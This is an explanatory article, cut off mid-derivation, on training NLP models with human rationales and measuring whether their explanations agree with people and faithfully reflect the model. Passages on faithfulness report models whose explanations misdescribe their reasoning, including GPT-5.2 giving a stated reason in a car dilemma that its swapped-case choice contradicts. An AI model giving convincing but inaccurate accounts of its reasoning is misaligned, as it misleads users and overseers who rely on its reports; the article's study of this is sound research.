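# Using a small amount of human supervision to make a model's explanations match human judgement

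## Why labels alone do not teach a model human reasons

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as film reviews sorted into positive and negative. Each label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. Learning from human explanations is a branch of machine learning that adds some of these reasons during training, often for only a small share of the examples because reasons take longer to collect than labels. Researchers first used this approach to make classifiers more accurate, and later to bring a model's explanations of its predictions closer to those a person would give.

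In the IMDb collection, a standard set of film reviews for training classifiers, the word "horror" predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* that no expert would mark the word as evidence that a review is negative. In their example, "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", a person asked to justify the label would highlight "lacks cohesion". A classifier trained only on labels can get the sentence right from either "horror" or "lacks cohesion", and the label does not indicate which one to use.

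The observation about "horror" comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 IMDb reviews and inspected its largest weights. "Horror" counted towards negative and "romantic" towards positive. Other words were even less plausible as reasons, with "script", "minutes" and "jesus" counting towards negative and "my" and "has" towards positive. They then paid crowd workers to rewrite each review so that its sentiment flipped, with no unnecessary changes. A negative review of a horror film became a positive review of a horror film. The classifier scored 80% on the original test reviews and 51% on the rewritten ones, about what guessing would score. The test is harsh, because everything a worker left in place still points towards the old label. But more labels of the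 same kind did not help much. With 19,000 training reviews, the two scores were 87.8% and 60.9%. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, dropped far less, from 87.4% to 82.2%, so pretraining seems to make up for part of what the labels lack.

### Many models fit the same labels

With "horror", the data actively reward a bad reason. Even where they don't, the labels usually leave the choice of reasons open. Write *L(f)* for the error of a model *f* and *L\** for the lowest error that any model of its kind achieves. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that come within a small tolerance ε of the best:

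*R*<sub>ε</sub> = { *f* : *L(f)* ≤ *L\** + ε }

Members of this set are about equally good at the task and may differ in everything else. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random choices made during training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. They took pairs of near-best networks that gave the same answer on the same input and compared their attributions, which are scores computed from the model for how much each part of the input influenced the prediction. The two networks could still differ in their highest-scoring features, and on tabular data these features generally overlapped least when the starting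 weights varied. Apicella and colleagues note that low overlap does not prove that two networks work by different causal mechanisms.

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) studies CamemBERT, a French language model, fine-tuned to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The French names of all five weekdays were among the words that received the most attention as signs of news. News reports often mention weekdays, but a reader explaining why an article is news probably wouldn't cite them.

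An explanation can be entirely accurate about a model and still describe what *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". If it matters which member is chosen, the choice requires information beyond the labels.

### Agreement and faithfulness

A rationale is the part of an input given as the reason for a label. In the review above, the human rationale is "lacks cohesion", the words a person would mark. A machine rationale is produced by or for a model, and there are two common ways to get one. One is to compute attributions for the predicting model and keep the words that score highest. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several ways to compute attributions, including deleting or masking a word to see how much the output changes, and taking the gradient of the output with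 respect to the word's internal representation. The other is to train an extractor, a component that selects or scores the parts of the input to show.

Agreement is how closely an explanation matches what people would give or accept as the reason; much of the literature calls it plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model in fact used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often run the two together, although an explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" as negative:

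| | The explanation shows "lacks cohesion" | The explanation shows "horror" |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used "lacks cohesion"** | Agrees with people, faithful | Does not agree, not faithful |
| **The model used "horror"** | Agrees with people, not faithful | Does not agree, faithful |

The label is right in all four cells, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy. The explanation in the bottom right cell looks bad but is useful because it exposes the shortcut, which the better-looking explanation in the bottom left cell hides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

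Experiments have found examples of both cells in the bottom row. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing with planted cues that gave away the class, such as a coloured square in the corner. Explanations of an uncorrected network could score well on faithfulness because they pointed at the square. When the training pushed attributions towards the garment, the share of attribution falling on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average across the planted cues. Accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points, so the explanations improved much more than the behaviour they were meant to describe.

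People can supervise agreement with human judgement directly, because someone can mark a review once and use the marks for any model. They can't supervise faithfulness this way. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no fixed ground truth, because the right explanation depends on how a particular model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations either, since anyone who already understood the model would not need them. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself, and Sun describes how to validate such tests as an open problem.

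### What people can supply, and where it acts

Two of the three main forms in which people give a model reasons are marked evidence and free text. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives an example from a dataset of sentence pairs. The first sentence describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, the second states that the child has brown hair, and the label is "contradiction". An annotator can mark the words "blond" and "brown" as evidence, or write that a blond child would not have brown hair. The written reason conveys that the two colours exclude each other, which the marks cannot, so many researchers expect free text to suit tasks that need background knowledge.

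A rule covers many examples at once by pairing a condition on the input with the label it supports, such as "awesome appears at least twice, so the review is positive". Rules and written reasons overlap in practice. Hartmann and Sonntag describe systems that translate a written explanation into a small program and run it on unlabelled text to produce extra, somewhat noisy labels.

Where in the system this supervision acts matters just as much. It may act on a component that produces explanations (an extractor or a text generator), which learns to imitate human rationales. If that component is separate from the predictor, the predictor doesn't change, and it may keep using "horror" while the extractor learns to display "lacks cohesion". Or the supervision may act on the predicting model, usually through an explanation penalty, an extra training loss that grows as the model's attributions depart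 from the human rationale. If this succeeded, the model would use different evidence, but the clothing experiment shows that the attributions can change without much else changing.

Some designs fall in between. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, have the extractor and predictor share most of their parameters, so human marks also shape the predictor indirectly. Other systems extract a passage first and give the predictor only that passage.

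### From better classifiers to better explanations

Asking annotators to highlight the reasons for their labels began as a way to get more out of their time. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, start from the credit assignment problem. Any word in a review could account for its label, and a model needs many examples to learn which ones do. So they asked annotators to highlight the phrases that recommended for or against seeing the film. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, typically marking eight or nine phrases in each.

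To use the marks, they made a contrast copy of each review for every highlighted phrase, with that phrase deleted. A good classifier should be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a linear classifier with weights *w*, an original review *x*, its contrast copy *v* and a label *y* of +1 or −1, the requirement is

*y* · *w* · (*x* − *v*) ≥ μ

where μ is a chosen margin and the training tolerates some violations at a cost. It is easy to see what this does to "horror". If all the weight sits on that word, deleting "lacks cohesion" changes nothing, the left side is zero, and the classifier pays the cost.

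With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. That is only about seven more correct classifications in a test set of 200, but the difference was statistically significant. Marking only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. In a timing study, three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to choose a label and mark phrases as to choose a label alone. The unmarked text was also useful, since a classifier trained on only the marked phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed.

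A year later Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, gave the idea a probabilistic form. They preferred marks to hand-written rules, which demand more analytical skill, and to lists of relevant features, which tie the data to one kind of model. In their account, the marks are noisy hints about the weights θ of the ideal classifier. Training looks for weights θ and a description φ of the annotator's habits that together maximise, apart from a term that keeps the parameters small,

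∏<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) · *p*<sub>φ</sub>(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*, θ)

The first factor predicts the label *y* of a review *x*. The second predicts the annotator's highlights *r* and depends on the classifier's weights θ, so those weights must also help predict what the person highlighted. If annotators keep highlighting "great", the model may account for this only by giving "great" more weight in classification. With 100 training reviews, accuracy rose by three to six points for each of four annotators.

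Zaidan and Eisner ran into an early form of a problem that appears in later work. When they weighted the two factors equally, the model got better at predicting the marks but noticeably worse at classifying. A hundred reviews have a hundred labels but about 74,000 words, each inside or outside a mark, so the marks outweighed the labels until Zaidan and Eisner cut the second factor's contribution to between 1/50 and 1/300. They readily accepted this because predicting the marks was never their goal.

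Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether training on human rationales improves a model's explanations. They trained two networks on the same film reviews. Both gave each sentence a weight, but only one learned its weights from rationales that people had marked. Crowd workers then compared the three highest-weighted sentences from each network on 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the network trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and the other network for 20%, and found the two equal for 36%. These preferences measure how well the explanations agreed with human judgement, since the workers could not know what either network had relied on.

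Pruthi and colleagues describe their task as the reverse of the one in the 2008 paper, because they use plentiful labels to help a model learn to find what people would mark. They call the output "evidence", meaning whatever lets a user check the label quickly, and treat it as a property of the task. On this view, an extractor can succeed without showing how the predictor works internally.

Such methods were hard to compare when each group used its own data and scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with labels and human rationales into one format, with fixed training and test sets. It also proposed separate scores for agreement with the human rationales and for faithfulness.

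| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length in tokens | Agreement between annotators (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment, from trial reports | 7,958 | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 6,363 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Claim supported or refuted | 97,957 | 327 | 0.85 |
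| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 24,029 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Commonsense multiple choice | 8,733 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 911,938 | 16 | 0.74 |

The last column gives Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly. People agree fairly well, but not completely, about what counts as evidence, so a model's agreement with them has to be compared with their agreement with each other. Some of the figures also come from small samples, such as the one for FEVER, which is based on 24 documents.

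Human marks can also be incomplete. The Movie Reviews data are the reviews marked in 2007, when annotators were told not to go out of their way to mark everything. A model that picks a good phrase the annotator skipped would lose points for it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive marks for some or all of the test documents in Movie Reviews, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, where the original marks might have been incomplete.

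## What it means for an explanation to agree with people

Researchers measure agreement in three ways. They compare an explanation with marks that people made in advance, ask people to rate the explanation, or ask people to guess from it what the model predicted. These measures can give different results. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" as positive and highlights "lacks cohesion", the same words people marked. The highlight scores perfectly on the first measure, but people will rate it poorly as a reason for "positive", and people who guess the prediction from it will guess wrong.

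### Overlap with human marks

DeYoung and colleagues use three overlap scores in the ERASER benchmark. For the first, token F1, suppose that an extractor marks "that lacks cohesion" in the six-word sentence and the person marked "lacks cohesion". Precision *P* is the share of the extractor's words that the person also marked, here 2/3. Recall *R* is the share of the person's words that the extractor found, here 2/2. Token F1 combines them:

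F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2 · (2/3) · 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

The second score, intersection-over-union (IOU) F1, compares unbroken runs of words, or spans. The IOU of two spans is the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. "That lacks cohesion" and "lacks cohesion" share two of three words, so their IOU is 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues count a machine span as a match if its IOU with some human span is above 0.5, and then compute precision, recall and F1 over spans instead of words. In this example the spans match despite the extra "that", so the IOU F1 is 1.

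| The extractor marks | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that lacks cohesion" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "horror" and "lacks cohesion" | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| every word | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Token F1 gives the first two rows the same score, although most people would find a stray "that" harmless and a stray "horror" misleading. The last row is a bigger problem, because an extractor that marks every word gets 0.5 without selecting anything. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, therefore prefer Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. They asked four open-weight language models to classify short English sentences from film reviews and then pick out the words that justified the label. Agreement with the human marks was moderate, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

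Many methods score every word without deciding which words to show. The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), does not require a cut-off. It is computed by adding words one at a time from the highest score down, recording precision and recall at each step, and taking the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the order is "horror", "lacks", "cohesion", and the human-marked words are "lacks" and "cohesion". Precision is 1/2 when recall reaches 1/2, and 2/3 when recall reaches 1. Summed in steps, the area is ½ · ½ + ½ · ⅔ ≈ 0.58. It would be 1 if the two human-marked words came first.

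Ranking words at random gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that people marked, so the same score can be well above chance on one dataset and below it on another. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, random scores got an AUPRC of 0.014 on the long trial reports of Evidence Inference and 0.594 on the short questions of CoS-E. Two of the three methods they compared with random scores did slightly worse than random on CoS-E.

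### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, and the usual scores for it need no human marks. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on input *x*, and *r* for the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

If the model relied on the rationale, deleting it should lower the probability a lot and keeping only the rationale should lower it very little. A faithful rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, *low* sufficiency. Here are invented numbers for a classifier that relies on "horror" and gives the full sentence a 0.90 probability of being negative:

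| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "lacks cohesion" | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Both scores are better for "horror", which does not overlap with the human marks. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

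They found that the two kinds of score could also favour different methods in practice. They compared attention weights, which a network uses to combine its words, with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the human marks on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, attention had an AUPRC of 0.42 and a comprehensiveness of 0.13, while LIME had 0.28 and 0.19.

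These scores also have weaknesses, because removing words from a text can change the prediction no matter which words are removed. On the film reviews, keeping only randomly chosen words lowered the probability by 0.33 on average, so a sufficiency score needs to be compared with a random baseline. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model that writes its own explanations can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful.

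### Asking people which explanation is better

Strout and colleagues argued that overlap is only somewhat useful, because a machine's reason can differ from a person's and still be a good one. So they had crowd workers compare their two networks directly. The supervised network, which was trained on human rationales, weighted each sentence by the estimated probability that a person would mark it.

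The workers saw each review with its label and chose the network whose three highlighted sentences better supported that label. Strout and colleagues discarded workers who failed a control question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree. Workers chose the supervised network for about two-thirds of the reviews for which they had a preference.

For one positive review, the label-only network ranked a plot sentence about the limits of New York society highest, while the supervised network chose one calling the performances "absolutely breathtaking". Labels alone had still taught the first network something, since workers preferred its sentences to three random ones on 57% of the reviews and preferred the random ones on only 16%.

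Because both networks had classified these reviews correctly, the label on the screen was both the true label and the prediction. Strout and colleagues also looked at the few reviews that both networks got wrong. The supervised network's explanations tended to contain sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the label-only network's contained more sentences that supported the right one. They leave open which is better. A user who wants to know why the model predicted "positive" needs sentences that support the prediction, but sentences that support the right answer may be more useful for finding mistakes.

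### Guessing the prediction

The user study in *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) included wrong predictions. The UNIREX method trains a classifier and an extractor together for accuracy, faithfulness and agreement with human marks. Five annotators saw 50 sentences from SST, a collection of film review sentences, with some words highlighted. For each sentence, they guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a second task, they also saw the prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it. Every system highlighted as many words as the human marks did.

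| Source of the highlights | Token F1 | Classifier accuracy | Correct guesses | Confidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX with a separate extractor | 0.73 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 0.51 | 93.7% | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX with attributions | 0.50 | 93.3% | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 0.71 | 81.3% | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| Human marks | – | – | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
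| No highlighting | – | – | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |

The first two columns come from the full test set. A2R+P, whose predictor sees only the words its extractor selects, is nearly the best system by overlap. Yet people guessed its predictions correctly less often than chance, and they were more confident in those guesses than in their guesses for any other system.

Chan and colleagues explain this by noting that the human annotators marked words to justify the correct label. An extractor that imitates them will therefore highlight reasons for the correct label even when the classifier has predicted the other one. For "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P highlighted much the same words as a person would but predicted "positive". All five annotators gave that explanation the lowest possible rating. Overlap scores don't reflect this mismatch because they are calculated without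 the prediction.

The explanation is convincing, but the 41.2% figure is probably not typical. Without highlights, the annotators named the correct sentiment 92% of the time. If they read A2R+P's sentences equally well, the system must have misclassified about 60% of the 50 sentences for them to guess only 41% of its predictions correctly. Its error rate on the full test set was 19%, and at that rate people would have guessed about three-quarters of its predictions.

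No model produced the highlights in the last two rows of the table, so Chan and colleagues scored those guesses against the correct label. They take the 81.2% for human marks as a sign of the gap between correct and predicted labels, but that condition involved no predicted label, so the misses must be the annotators' own. Nor does 83.6% against 81.2% show that UNIREX's highlights beat human ones, since the first figure measures matches with predicted labels and the second measures matches with correct ones. There is little evidence that any of the highlights helped. A person who ignored them and just read the sentence would match a classifier with 94% accuracy about 87% of the time, which is better than annotators did with any system. Guessing the sentiment of a short sentence may be too easy for highlights to add much.

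### How far people agree with each other

The five annotators also disagreed with each other. Chan and colleagues report that Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two annotators, was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for the ratings. The last two figures somewhat understate agreement, because the measure counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 1 and a 5. That doesn't explain the low agreement on the guesses, which had only two options. One person's judgement of one explanation is therefore weak evidence, though averages over 50 sentences can separate a good system from a bad one.

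People agree more when they mark evidence than when they rate it, at least on easy material. The lowest κ for the marks in ERASER was 0.62. The advantage disappears on harder material. When Brandl and Eberle had three personally instructed annotators mark Wikipedia snippets that supported or refuted claims about climate change, agreement was only 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, mentions neither a period nor a place, so the annotators had to decide for themselves which snippets were relevant.

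People who agree on a label may still disagree on the reason for it. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studies pairs of sentences for which people decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). People may choose the same label for different reasons, or different labels for similar reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives an example in which even a single annotator was inconsistent about whether a scene was in Colorado. The annotator once chose "neutral" because it could be Colorado, and once "contradiction" because there was no evidence that it was.

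Some of this variation is personal, not random. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators differ in how often they use each label and whom they tend to agree with, and argues that a model can learn an individual's way of explaining. If so, collecting more marks and averaging them will produce a majority view that depends on who took part, not a single human intuition. The result also depends on how researchers process the marks. Brandl and Eberle, for example, kept only the marks of annotators who had chosen the correct sentiment, then averaged them and applied a cut-off.

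Still, people evidently agree enough about what counts as a reason in a film review for one person's judgement to be worth teaching to a model. The marks that trained Strout and colleagues' supervised network came from a single annotator, one of the researchers behind the 2007 film-review data. Crowd workers who had never seen those marks preferred the resulting explanations by two to one.

### Predicting what the model will do next

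In a harder test, called counterfactual simulation, a person sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, first without the explanation and then with it. This tests more than agreement, because a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model should lead to wrong predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, accordingly use it to measure faithfulness. They gave 18 language models short profiles, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes/no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar profile. If *A* is the predictors' accuracy, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

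gain = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

An explanation that raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 84% has a gain of 20%, because it removes a fifth of their errors. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%, but between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. But it chose to swerve when the men and women switched places.

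Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the same idea to compare attributions with reasons that models write themselves. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. Three language models answered both questions. The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. Hong and Roth put them into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini acted as judge and predicted each model's second answer. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in how often the judge's prediction matched exactly:

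| Explanation shown to the judge | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attributions reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
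| Word with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Neither attributions nor reasons the model writes itself are clearly better. A quoted sentence was far more useful than a reason written after the fact, but explanations that were far less readable did better than the fluent rewording. Single words, which much of the research on human rationales uses as its unit, were useless for this purpose.

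It is less clear how much the judge learned about the *model*. The prompt that Hong and Roth print contains the questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or describes the passage therefore gives the judge information it can use to answer the second question itself. In one case, the judge first guessed that an "Office of Eastern Medicine" dated from 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions no such office, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

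Two checks support this reading. Qwen's reasoning helped the judge predict Llama's answers almost as much as Llama's own did (22.8 points against 24.0), and Hong and Roth also conclude that most of the reasoning's benefit comes from information about the task. The choice of sentence matters, since a random sentence from the passage gained only 4.5 points for Llama, against 16.9 for its top sentence. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as judge, the top sentence's gain fell to 3.9 points, while the reasoning kept most of its gain, at 17.9. Mayne and colleagues' test is less open to the objection, because their predictors see the full profiles. In that test, a model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

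The benefit also depends on who is predicting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because their specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

A model's explanations may do little to help people predict its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the same items, an AI judge's guesses matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

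## Learning to mark evidence when only some examples are annotated

In partly annotated training, every example has a label but only some have a human rationale. The aim is to train an extractor that marks evidence in new texts much as a person would. Researchers have tried three main designs, mostly on BERT or on smaller and older networks. One extracts a rationale and predicts the label from that alone. Another predicts the label from the whole text and then extracts the evidence for it. The third trains a predictor and an extractor in parallel, with extra losses that link the two.

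### Extract, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained an extractor without any human marks. Their data were beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) reused the method in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* and describe it step by step:

1. The extractor reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale.
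2. It draws a yes/no decision for each word from these probabilities.
3. The predictor receives only the selected words and predicts the label.
4. Training adjusts both networks to lower the prediction error plus a charge for long or scattered rationales.

If *z<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the extractor selects word *t* and 0 otherwise, the charge is

λ<sub>1</sub> Σ *z<sub>t</sub>* + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ |*z<sub>t</sub>* − *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>|

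The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts switches between selected and unselected words. Lei and colleagues set λ<sub>2</sub> to twice λ<sub>1</sub>. In "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", the penalty is 4λ<sub>1</sub> for selecting "lacks cohesion" and 8λ<sub>1</sub> for selecting "horror" and "cohesion", because the second selection has three switches instead of one.

The extractor is trained without examples of what a person would mark, so the method depends on a short passage that is sufficient for the prediction also being the one people would point to. This worked well on beer reviews. For appearance, smell and palate, 96%, 95% and 80% of the selected words fell inside the passages that people had marked for testing. A network that ranked words by attention got 81%, 88% and 65% with rationales of about the same length. But the training data favoured the method,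 because Lei and colleagues used subsets of the reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were less correlated. Otherwise, praise for the smell could have predicted the rating for appearance.

The yes/no draws in step 2 make training difficult because they have no gradient. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes a selection more likely if it led to a good prediction. Later researchers found REINFORCE unstable. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), Bastings, Aziz and Titov replaced the draws with continuous values that can still be exactly zero, so ordinary gradient training works. Their method had lower prediction error than the original.

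### Setting the length in advance

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences and use BERT for both extractor and predictor. They start from the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing an input *X* into a shorter version *Z* that still predicts the label *Y*. It minimises

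*I*(*X*, *Z*) − β *I*(*Z*, *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. These terms are hard to compute for text, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a bound that they can train on:

*L* = E<sub>*m*</sub>[ −log *q*(*y* | *m* ⊙ *x*) ] + β Σ<sub>*j*</sub> KL( *p<sub>j</sub>* ‖ π )

The mask *m* has a 1 for each selected sentence and a 0 for each hidden one, and *m* ⊙ *x* is the text with the hidden sentences blanked out. The first term is the predictor's average error over masks drawn from the extractor. In the second, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the extractor selects sentence *j*, and π is the share of sentences that the rationale should take up. The KL divergence measures how far one is from the other:

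KL( *p* ‖ π ) = *p* log(*p*/π) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − π))

When π is 0.2, a sentence with a selection probability of 0.2 incurs no penalty. The penalty is 0.18 at a probability of 0.01 (near-certain exclusion) and 1.15 at 0.9 (confident selection). The extractor can therefore drop a sentence with little penalty, but keeping one must lower the prediction error noticeably to offset the larger penalty.

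Researchers can set π to the share of text that people mark, or tune it. Paranjape and colleagues used values from 0.2 to 0.4, and their rationales were close to the intended length. On BoolQ, with a target of 20% of sentences, their extractor selected 22% on average, while one trained with a more conventional length penalty selected 4%.

When some examples have human marks, Paranjape and colleagues drop the KL term and use the marks instead:

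*L* = E<sub>*m*</sub>[ −log *q*(*y* | *m* ⊙ *x*) ] + γ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> −*m̂<sub>j</sub>* log *p<sub>j</sub>*

Here *m̂<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if a person marked sentence *j* and 0 otherwise, so an unmarked sentence adds nothing to the second term, whatever its selection probability. An extractor could bring the term to zero by selecting every sentence, and the predictor would then read the full text. Examples without marks contribute only the prediction error, which doesn't limit how much text the extractor selects either.

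The rationales stay short mainly because, at test time, the system ranks the sentences by probability and shows only the top share π. The marks therefore only have to move the right sentences up the ranking. The printed formula may also be incomplete. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this loss as binary cross-entropy, which normally has a second half, −(1 − *m̂<sub>j</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*), that penalises selecting unmarked sentences. The paper prints the same one-sided term for its own method and also calls it binary cross-entropy, so omitting the second half may just be a common shorthand.

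Paranjape and colleagues tested the method with human rationales for 25% of the training examples. The label scores are F1 scores, and agreement is IOU F1:

| Task | Label score, full text | Label score, no marks | Label score, 25% marked | Agreement, no marks | Agreement, 25% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 45.5 | 66.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.3 | 54.4 |
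| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The agreement scores are lenient, because two spans count as a match at an IOU of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in ERASER. Still, agreement more than doubled on MultiRC, and on FEVER and MultiRC the predictor scored almost as high as a BERT that reads the full text. On BoolQ agreement nearly doubled, but the label score fell. Paranjape and colleagues count BoolQ among the tasks on which they match the full-text model, which is generous, since their model scored 63.4 and the full-text model 65.6.

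The result on Evidence Inference was weak because only 51.8% of the passages given to BERT contained any marked evidence. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so a word-matching heuristic first chose one passage from each trial report. On Movie Reviews, people had marked phrases, but the extractor could select only whole sentences.

The FEVER result is less certain than it looks. In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) reran the method and scored agreement by whole sentences. Human annotations raised F1 from 23.1 to 52.7 on MultiRC, but on FEVER, F1 was 38.9 without them and 38.4 with them. The different scoring makes these numbers hard to compare directly with the original results, but it doesn't explain why the annotations made no difference on FEVER.

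### Predict, then extract

Pruthi and colleagues reverse the order, and some basic probability shows why this suits partly annotated data. Write *x* for a text, *y* for its label and *e* for its evidence, a list with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word. All *n* training examples have labels, but only *m* of them have marks. The joint probability of label and evidence can be split in two ways:

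*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*e* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*)

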